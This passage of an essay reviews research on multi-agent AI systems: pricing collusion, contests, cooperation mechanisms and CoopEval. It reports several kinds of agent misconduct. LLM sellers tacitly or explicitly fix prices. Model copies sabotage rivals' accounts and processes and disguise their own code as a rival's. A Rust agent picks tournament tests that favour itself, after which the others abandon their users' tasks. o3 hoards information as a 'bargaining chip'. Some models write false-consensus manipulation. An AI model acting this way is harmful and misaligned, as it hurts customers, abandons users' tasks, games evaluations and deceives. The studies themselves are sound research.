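where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With 100 agents who each use the resource half the time, average demand is 50 and its standard deviation is 5 if they choose independently. A correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 16.5, so the system needs far more spare capacity to avoid overload. In the groups with a shared personality, however, choices were almost uncorrelated. The overload there came mainly from agents who tried to use the resource too often.

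Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives better evidence that current models make similar choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their code branch the same name. In another, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. Checking more often helps one agent get ahead, but when all of them do it, they mostly add traffic.

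### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Agents who compete for places in a queue would do better if they cooperated, and so would everyone who depends on the queue, but when sellers cooperate over prices, their customers pay more. *Collusion* usually means an agreement to keep prices high, but sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Researchers often call this tacit collusion.

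Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers choose one of four similar products or buy nothing. Lee calculates the price in the equilibrium of a single round and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. For a price p charged by all four, the standard formula for buyers' surplus under this kind of demand is

0.25 × ln(1 + 4e^((2 − p)/0.25))

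The table adds this surplus to the sellers' profits. The last column is an invented case in which sellers overshoot the most profitable price.

| | Competitive equilibrium | Joint monopoly | Overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Sellers' combined profit | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.39 |

When the sellers stop competing and charge the monopoly price, they gain 0.48 and the buyers lose 0.66. The loss exceeds the gain because some buyers who would have paid more than the product costs to make now buy nothing. In a study that counted only the sellers, welfare would appear to rise by nearly 150%, although total welfare falls by 13%.

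Each seller still has a reason to undercut. Lee calculates that a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers each rival's profit to 0.08. The sellers are therefore playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If they play grim trigger, high prices can last as long as the chance of another round is above about 0.56. The foresight that helps two players cooperate in a long prisoner's dilemma also helps sellers keep prices high.

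In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed that language models can reach this outcome without instructions to collude. Two agents repeatedly set prices in a similar market, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. Each received both prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula or the information that its rival was a program. The agents could not exchange messages. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and results were similar when agents bid in first-price auctions.

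Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly maximum. Agents given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars.

To test whether that reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with notes, taken from other runs, that recommended avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also responded to a rival's low price with low prices for several rounds, which gives the rival a reason not to cut its price.

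### Do stronger models collude more?

Evidence from human managers suggests that skill can raise prices. Fish and colleagues describe a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) in which managers with higher cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high. Managers with lower skills preferred to undercut their competitors and overestimated how profitable this would be. In practice they set lower prices, which presumably benefited their customers, but they also got into more price wars and earned less.

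The results for language models are less clear. In their 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort also set prices above the competitive level. A large advance in capability did not remove the behavior, but this does not show that it made collusion more severe. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in over 98% of rounds, while open models tended to price below it. One open model, Llama 3.1 8B, sold below cost for most of its runs under a prompt that emphasized competition. The stronger model was more collusive in this comparison, but the models also came from different developers and were trained differently.

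Lee's experiment shows how large such differences can be among models of the same commercial tier. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies, set to minimum reasoning, and ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured the following shares of the extra profit available from a monopoly.

| Model | Share of the extra profit |
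|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so competition does not explain its failure. This resembles the overshooting case above, in which more skilled sellers would charge less and buyers and sellers would both gain. Lee attributes the differences between the models to disposition, since they are similar in cost and size class. But those similarities control only roughly for strategic skill, and GPT-5 nano's failure to find a profitable price looks like a lack of that skill.

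When Lee mixed the models, Gemini led prices up but DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled highest, and the other models priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. In a market like this, an owner who switches from a model that leads prices up to one that prices just below the leader may take profit from the other sellers while customers still pay the high price.

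Differences in model size alone also seem to do little to prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a 14-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model kept the price high and the smaller one followed. When the researchers told agents running on GPT-5-mini not to collude, prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost and below the competitive equilibrium. The agents' earlier high prices were evidently not due to an inability to price competitively.

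In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listing to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic does not report how high the prices went or compare models on this task, so the experiments can't show whether its stronger models collude more.

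Collusion may also depend on how many sellers have capable software. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). The study found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A test of one advanced agent against ordinary competitors would have missed the harm to drivers.

### Spending to win a fixed prize

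Firms that collude avoid the cost of competing with each other. When rivals do compete, their combined spending may come close to the value of the prize. Economists study such spending with a model named after Gordon Tullock. In the simplest version, two players compete for a prize worth 100. They spend x and y, neither gets the money back, and the first player wins with probability x/(x + y). Lawsuits, lobbying and advertising can work roughly like this.

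The first player's average payoff is

100x/(x + y) − x

Spending one more unit is worthwhile until the gain in winning chances is worth exactly 1:

100y/(x + y)² = 1

The second player faces the same condition with x and y swapped, so the two spend the same amount. Putting y = x into the equation gives 100/(4x) = 1, so each spends 25, and together they spend half the value of the prize.

Now suppose one unit of the first player's spending is as effective as three of the second's, so the first wins with probability 3x/(3x + y). The two conditions become

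300y/(3x + y)² = 1 and 300x/(3x + y)² = 1

Again x = y, and each player spends 300/16, or 18.75. The stronger player wins three times in four. The weaker player has less reason to spend because an extra unit now adds less to its chance of winning, and the stronger player can then spend less too.

If the probability of winning is instead x²/(x² + y²), a small lead in spending gives a larger advantage. The condition for equal players becomes 50/x = 1, so each spends 50, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth.

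| Contest | Each spends | Average payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 25 | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| One player three times as effective | 18.75 | 56.25 and 6.25 | 62.5 |
| Both players three times as effective | 25 | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| Equal players, outcomes twice as sharp | 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When only one player becomes more effective, he gains 31.25. Of this, 18.75 comes from the other player and 12.5 from lower spending. When the other player catches up, the saving disappears. A skill gap therefore reduces waste in this contest but makes the division much less equal. Better agents could also increase waste, without giving either side an advantage, if they make small differences in effort more decisive. This could happen, for instance, if they never miss a flaw in the rival's case.

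Choosing well how much to spend is different from being more effective, and is closer to strategic skill as defined at the start. This kind of skill reduces waste when the players had been spending too much and increases it when they had been holding back. In the basic contest, the best reply to a rival who spends y is to spend 10√y − y. If two unskilled players each spend 40, they keep only 10 each. When one learns to play a best response, he cuts his spending to about 23 and both players gain, raising their combined payoff from 20 to 37. If the two had each spent only 10, they would have kept 40 each. The player who learns then raises his spending to about 22, and the combined payoff falls from 80 to 68. Once both play best responses to each other, the combined payoff is 50 in either case.

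Not all such spending is wasted. Two laboratories that race to develop a vaccine may both produce useful research, and a court case may establish facts that matter to other people. The model also assumes that the prize is worth the same whoever wins it. If the better supplier wins a contract more often than it would by a coin flip, the gain from choosing that supplier offsets some of the spending.

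Anthropic observed a more destructive contest among three copies of the same model. Each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. In every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's, none of which improved any version of the program.

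Anthropic ran 120 such conflicts for each model. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98% ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or did not end within the four hours. However, Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before negotiating, and Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly. Anthropic did not measure the damage or the computing resources used, so we can't tell how much the truces improved welfare.

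In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep the version of the program that performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

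## Rules that change whether skill helps

When one owner switches agents, another may do best to switch too, so choosing agents is itself a game, played before any agent acts. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) describe this game in *Position* and argue that a third party should help shape it. They added data from bargaining models in a 2026 version, *Agentic AI Design should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*.

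### Choosing an agent as a game

In the main example, two owners' agents bargain over a contract. Each owner picks an expensive strong model or a cheap weak one. The second owner can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The table shows payoffs after costs, with the first owner's first and the total in brackets.

| Second owner's choice | First owner picks strong | First owner picks weak |
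|---|---|---|
| **Strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 (8.14) | 4.84, 2.24 (7.08) |
| **Weak, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 (8.22) | 4.62, 3.85 (8.47) |
| **Strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 (7.46) | 4.05, 2.36 (6.41) |
| **Weak, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 (7.55) | 3.90, 3.90 (7.80) |

The first owner's dominant choice is the weak model, and the second's is the weak model with the tool. Each gets 3.90, although both would do better with two strong models and no tool. A strong model increases the surplus for both owners, but its owner pays the whole cost, so neither buys one. The tool adds 0.24 to the surplus and costs 0.91, but it moves about 8% of the surplus to its owner. If both owners have weak models, adding the tool gains the second owner 0.05 but takes 0.72 from the first, which reduces their combined payoff by 0.67.

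The simplest remedy is for the platform to ban the tool. Both owners still choose weak models, but their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. The second owner loses 0.05, but the first gains 0.72 and could compensate the second. The ban helps only because the tool is expensive. If the tool cost 0.10, it would add 0.14 to the total, and a ban would forgo that gain. A platform therefore needs to know the owners' costs. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that a badly designed intervention can do more harm than good.

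A platform can also change the incentives without banning anything. Suppose two owners each choose a message format for their agents. They get 5 and 3 if both use the first format, 3 and 5 if both use the second, and −2 each if they choose differently. If the platform promises 8 to any owner who uses the first format alone, that format becomes each owner's best choice whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform never has to pay. The platform could instead flip a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither would gain by ignoring the advice, and each would get 4 on average.

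Madmon and Tennenholtz tested this on real data. They took average payoffs from bargaining games between 13 older models and calculated which models two self-interested owners would choose. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models raised equilibrium welfare by 11.3%, but only if the platform also removed Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model allowed, there was another equilibrium with lower welfare than under no restriction. Recommending pairs of models and offering vouchers for following the advice raised welfare by 29.6%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original welfare. No owners took part, so the figures assume that people would choose as the theory predicts.

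### Four ways to change the best reply

Rules can also change the game agents play after their owners choose them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players first sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.

| With the contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

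A player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant. The payment only moves money between the players, and neither pays if both cooperate.

The contract reverses the effect of skill. The table shows total payoffs when the players flip a coin or play a best response, as in the earlier comparison.

| Pair | Without the contract | With the contract |
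|---|---|---|
| Two coin-flippers | 3 | 3 |
| One skilled, one coin-flipper | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Two skilled players | 2 | 4 |

*Mediation* lets a player hand the decision to a third party that has announced its plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the partner doesn't delegate, a player gets the same by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner also delegates.

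This mediator also takes advantage of a partner who cooperates without delegating. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) argues that punishing mediators like this one produce low welfare when players are not at equilibrium, and proposes one that tries to help those who delegate without making anyone worse off. A mediator could instead cancel the deal when only one side delegates. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a marketplace where agents vote on mediators, and tells the agents that this design prevents exploitation but may discourage use.

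Repetition and reputation keep the payoff rules of each round the same but lower what a defector can expect to earn in later rounds. In a repeated game, the same partner can retaliate, for example by playing grim trigger. With reputation, partners change every round, but each new partner sees the player's record. A record of defections is ambiguous because the player may have been punishing someone who deserved it. To tell, the new partner needs to see whom the player defected against and what those players had done before.

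Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium that produces the better outcome. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. But the bad equilibrium remains too, since players can still refuse every contract and defect.

### Agents that read each other's code

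In 2004, Tennenholtz proposed another way to change the best reply. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. In a *program equilibrium*, no player can gain by submitting a different program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. A copy earns 2 against this program, while any other program faces defection and earns at most 1. Two copies therefore cooperate in a single round without a contract.

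These programs would defect if their code differed by even a single space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem with programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. These can cooperate with programs unlike themselves, but never with one that defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler program, which cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Every earlier simulation then copies that choice, so both programs always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates only 5% of the time.

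Reading code can also help a player exploit others. If a program's code shows that it always cooperates, its opponent can defect and get a payoff of 3. Letting players read each other's code protects only those whose cooperation depends on what they read.

AI agents are harder to read than these short programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes significant practical hurdles and uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's policy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python strategies for each other to inspect, and some of these strategies parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it. An owner would also need some assurance that the other side will run the same code the owner read.

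### CoopEval's comparison of mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to see whether language models would find the cooperative equilibria that their theorem promises. They used four social dilemmas.

| Game | How it works | All cooperate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Give up 1 to provide the other with 2 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Traveler's dilemma | Two sellers name prices from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the other | 5 each | 2 each |
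| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest more, the other whether to share the returns | 10 each | 4 each |
| Public goods | Three players share a pool that pays out 1.5 times what they put in | 1.5 each | 1 each |

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed at random. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

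In the repetition and reputation games, players saw the last three rounds, and the stated chance of another round was 0.8. One version of the reputation game showed the partner's recent games, and the other also showed the histories of the partner's earlier partners. In the mediation and contract games, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they played under the winning design. The scores below run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

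| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.227 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, so their order is uncertain. The drop from repetition to reputation is clearer. Models that cooperated fairly well with a steady partner mostly failed to do so when partners changed, even though they could see each partner's record. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. Once a few players defect, this pattern can spread distrust to partners who weren't involved.

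In theory, the longer histories should help players tell a justified defection from an unjustified one, but the models did worse with them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that some mechanisms are easier than others for a model to turn into a decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate, but the model has to interpret a record. He also cautions that CoopEval tested particular versions of each mechanism. A reputation system with an agreed standard of good behavior might do better.

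The "after selection" column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gained users over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that had cooperated much, and lowered welfare. With a mechanism, selection raised welfare, because models that had often defected or failed to delegate lost users and the remaining ones met more cooperators. GPT-4o resembles the coin-flipper in the table above. It sometimes recognised the dominant action but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable", which helped the group in the plain dilemmas but hurt it under mediation and contracts.

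Selecting for payoff is close to selecting for strategic skill, so this is good evidence that rules can make skill benefit the group. But the simulation only selected among six existing models, so it could not produce an agent designed to exploit the mechanisms. Tewolde lists a test with such an agent as ongoing work.

Even when total welfare was high, scores differed widely between models. Under contracts, before selection, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, Claude 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, and did so at others' expense, either through contract payments or by defecting against cooperators. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

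Skill also mattered in writing the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, 81% to 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time. A group needs only one good proposal, provided its members recognise it and vote for it.

### Better rules or better reasoning

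CoopEval changed the rules but kept the models fixed. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, varied both across four kinds of collective failure to find out when a group needs better rules and when it needs better reasoners.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Access and routing | The group holds all the clues, but nobody sees enough of them | Pooling checked clues gave a small model a 58-point lead over a large one |
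| Admission and dependence | False or repeated reports count as evidence | Checking reports against their source gave a 68-point lead when several repeated the same error |
| Maintenance and incentives | Shared records go out of date, or agents misreport for private gain | Audits of 10% of reports doubled accuracy in a simulation |
| Representation and action | The evidence is good, but the deciding agent can't use its format | The same passages in a plain list gave 6.7 points more accuracy than in a graph-style format |

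The main comparisons were between a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that worked under a rule and one with 70 billion that worked without it but made as many calls. Han also tested versions of the rule that kept the procedure but broke the signal it relied on. If a group does just as well with the broken rule, the improvement must come from something else, such as extra computation.

The clue test shows why a better reasoner may not help. A stronger model can reason better about the clues it sees, but it can't deduce a clue that nobody has shown it. In the test, the group had to pick the correct answer out of 12 using 16 cards, none of which was enough alone. The group using the rule was right 26% of the time when the agents' cards covered 36% of the decisive clues, and always right when they covered all of them.

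A model that reasons well enough to do the rule's work itself does as well without the rule. In three tests where models received the raw material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from a working rule than from a broken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained something in some tests, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. A trained search component also scored 7 points higher than a hand-written rule for finding relevant passages. The large leads over the 70-billion-parameter model may therefore shrink or disappear with current systems.

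However, Han measured accuracy, mostly in groups with a common goal. Better reasoning can replace rules that organise information more easily than rules that change incentives, because a model that can sort reliable evidence from unreliable evidence no longer needs a rule to do it, while a model that understands a one-shot prisoner's dilemma still has a reason to defect. The evidence on incentives is also thinner. The audit result came from simulated agents, and when Han gave Llama and Mistral models 2,400 chances to misreport, they never did.

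### Who enforces the rules

In CoopEval, the software carried out every contract without cost or error. Real enforcement has to detect defection and collect the payment. If a lone defector must pay t and enforcement succeeds with probability q, cooperation is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma above when

q · t > 1

With the payment of 2, enforcement has to succeed more than half the time to stop defection from being dominant. If a more skilled agent hides its defections so well that the success rate falls from 80% to 40%, defection becomes dominant again. A larger payment can make up for weak detection, unless there is no detection at all. In Han's simulation, sanctions of four different sizes had no effect when auditors couldn't recognise a false report.

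The other mechanisms have versions of the same problem. Reputation fails if an owner can replace an agent that has a bad record. Mediation works only if an agent cannot pretend to delegate and then act for itself, an assumption that *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states explicitly. Players also have to trust the mediator. *The power of mediators* (2025) proves that even a malicious mediator cannot push equilibrium welfare below half the best possible in one class of games, where each extra user of a resource adds less than the one before. This limit is useful, but a loss of up to half is still large.

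### Loopholes in the rules

Skilled players may also influence which rules apply. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a regulator who predicts which models two owners, Alice and Bob, will use and picks the bargaining rules that make their payoffs most equal. At first, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. Under the existing rules she would use it and the payoffs would become less equal, so the regulator switches rules. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, but its availability has raised Alice's payoff to 0.52 and lowered Bob's to 0.46. Their total has fallen slightly.

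Keeping the rules fixed is also risky. Across more than 50,000 simulated cases, when a regulator ignored a new model, the regulator's own measure of success got worse about 40% of the time. New models did more good when the regulator aimed for total welfare instead of equality. Shapira and colleagues calculated these results from stored games by adding one model at a time. They found opportunities for manipulation but did not test whether an owner or an agent would spot them.

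### People outside the agreement

A contract that makes cooperation the dominant strategy raises the pair's total from 2 to 4. If their cooperation reduces outsiders' welfare by 3, as it might when two sellers agree on prices, total welfare falls by 1. The theorem behind CoopEval does not rule out this loss, because it requires only that the players prefer the new outcome. More skilled agents would reach such an agreement more reliably, and a better enforcement system would help them keep it.

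Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating outsiders who stand to lose a lot as players in the game. The two agents would no longer gain by cooperating if they had to compensate the outsiders for their loss of 3. This requires someone to represent the outsiders and know how much they lose, but the agents who sign the contract have no reason to disclose that amount.

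## Telling skill apart from willingness to cooperate

CoopEval could measure the effect of a rule because it changed the rule and kept the models the same. The effect of skill is harder to measure, because researchers usually get a more skilled agent by switching to a different model. The new model has also been trained differently, and it may have different default behavior or interpret the same prompt differently. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models contributed less to a public good than ordinary ones, but any of these differences could have been the cause.

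The right response to a strong model's defection depends on why it defects. If it defects because it is skilled enough to find that defection benefits it, making other models stronger will probably lower welfare too. If it defects because its developer trained it on competitive games, different training might stop it from defecting without making it less skilled. Comparing more models won't separate these causes if developers tend to change skill and training together.

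### Helping that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed the usual reason to defect. Ten copies of a model worked in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. Agents could request pieces and send copies of their own without limit or cost, and a public directory showed who held what. A completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. The researchers prompted all the agents to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

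Sending a piece does not change the sender's revenue, so agents should need only the instruction to decide what to do. The best policy is to request everything missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A script that followed this policy finished 204 on average.

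Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate inability from unwillingness. In one version, the software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total.

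| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

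The study found no clear relationship between performance and general capability. Across all eight models, the correlation between performance and a general capability rating was 0.16, and with so few models a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The weaker o3-mini did complete three times as many tasks as o3, but that one comparison doesn't show that more capable models generally perform worse.

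o3's poor results clearly did not come from a general lack of ability, since it reached 95% when the software did the sending. But 39.3% of its private notes contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. The prompt did not mention bargaining, so o3 may have misread a shared task as a negotiation rather than understood the task and refused to help.

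The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Its results fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over requesting, although this should have made its job easier. In this version it also failed to submit 39% of its ready tasks (those it had all the information for), up from about 5%. The many automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. Even o3 left more than half of its ready tasks unsubmitted in this version, so withholding doesn't explain o3's whole shortfall.

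Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. A $1,000 bonus for each piece shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, half of the maximum, while spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised it to 63. For GPT-5-mini, the instructions doubled output and the bonus raised it by 75%. Yadav and colleagues interpret the instructions as addressing inability and the bonus as addressing unwillingness. However, the instructions also told agents to send what others requested, so they could have helped with either problem.

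The third remedy hid the other agents' revenue, in case the models were trying to beat each other. It raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. But it also removed the agents' records of their earlier thoughts, so we can't attribute the changes to less rivalry alone.

### Cooperation by default

A model may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to the situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested this with a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of what they have left with probability p.

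If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. These amounts are equal when p is one half, so the group does best to contribute nothing when p is lower and to reach the target when p is higher. When p is zero, contributing reduces what the player keeps and protects nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can justify it.

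The table shows the average total contribution when six copies of a model played together. The standard prompt gave the players no goal. For the other columns, each player was told to care only about its own final cash.

| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Own cash, no risk | Own cash, 10% risk | Own cash, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
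| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the standard prompt, four of the five models paid about as much at zero risk as at other risk levels. Stating the goal stopped most of this waste, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from contributing little at low risk to a fair share at high risk. In separate questions, Luna, Claude and Gemini mostly identified which strategy paid more on average, yet under the standard prompt they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. (A very cautious player might contribute a fair share even at 10% risk, which is why the results at zero risk are more telling.)

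Gemini players each contribute 20 units whatever the risk. At 90% risk, this is the best the group can do, and an observer might take it for skilled cooperation. At 10% risk, it leaves each player with 20 units when they could have expected 36. A more skilled group would contribute less at 10% risk and be better off, so a fall in cooperation doesn't necessarily mean a fall in welfare. Success rates can also mislead, since groups of Gemini and groups of Grok always reached the target, but Gemini players kept an average of 20 units across all risk levels and Grok players kept 5.

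Tests with other partners revealed more than self-play did. When five scripted partners never contributed, the remaining player could not reach the target of 120 alone, but Qwen and Grok each put in more than 11 units after success had become impossible. Gemini always reached the target when it played with copies of itself, but when Qwen took one of the six seats, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually skipped the last contribution, and the others had not put in enough extra to cover it. The study covers one game and one wording of the goal, so other instructions might produce more flexible play.

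### Cooperation under pressure

In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) compare what models can do with what they tend to do under pressure. They wrote ten scenarios about local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter, and asked seven models to help one side. In one prompt, they asked for a strong statement that openly acknowledged another group's main concern. In a second, they asked for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less space for the opposition. In a third, they asked the model to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed.

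A language model scored the answers without seeing which condition they came from. The table shows how much the answers from five of the models enabled manipulation, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| Model | Open advocacy | Subtle pressure | False consensus | Refused or redirected false consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 20% |
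| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0% |

Claude Haiku always refused or redirected the blatant request, but under subtle pressure it had the highest manipulation score of the seven models. Testing only the blatant request would therefore make it look safe. Lack of ability can't explain the change, since both Claude models scored near the maximum when asked to propose a fair compromise. On average across all seven models, subtle pressure raised the manipulation score by 1.17 points and lowered the score for preserving opposing views by 1.67.

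Some of that second change is obedience, because the prompt asked for less space for the opposition. Qwen 1.5B, the weakest model, lost only 0.2 points on this score, but it had less to lose because it started at 2.9, while most of the others started above 4.5. Comparing the models only by how much their scores changed would therefore make Qwen 1.5B look the most resistant to pressure, even though it was weak from the start.

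A short system prompt with instructions to consider everyone affected and redirect manipulative requests lowered GPT-5.4's manipulation score from 2.1 to 1.3. Shah and colleagues describe the evaluation as a pilot. Its scenarios were synthetic, and its main judge was a Claude model.

### What a contest ranking measures

Giving every entrant the same language model can limit the differences between agents. The Concordia contest did this, as Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Contestants submitted only the code around the model, which could manage the agent's memory or do calculations. Their agents played in five simulated settings, including haggling and a labour dispute, and the final scenarios were new to them. Copies of an agent made up most of the group in some scenarios,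 while in others the agent joined players who had a different strategy. The top five agents then played each other.

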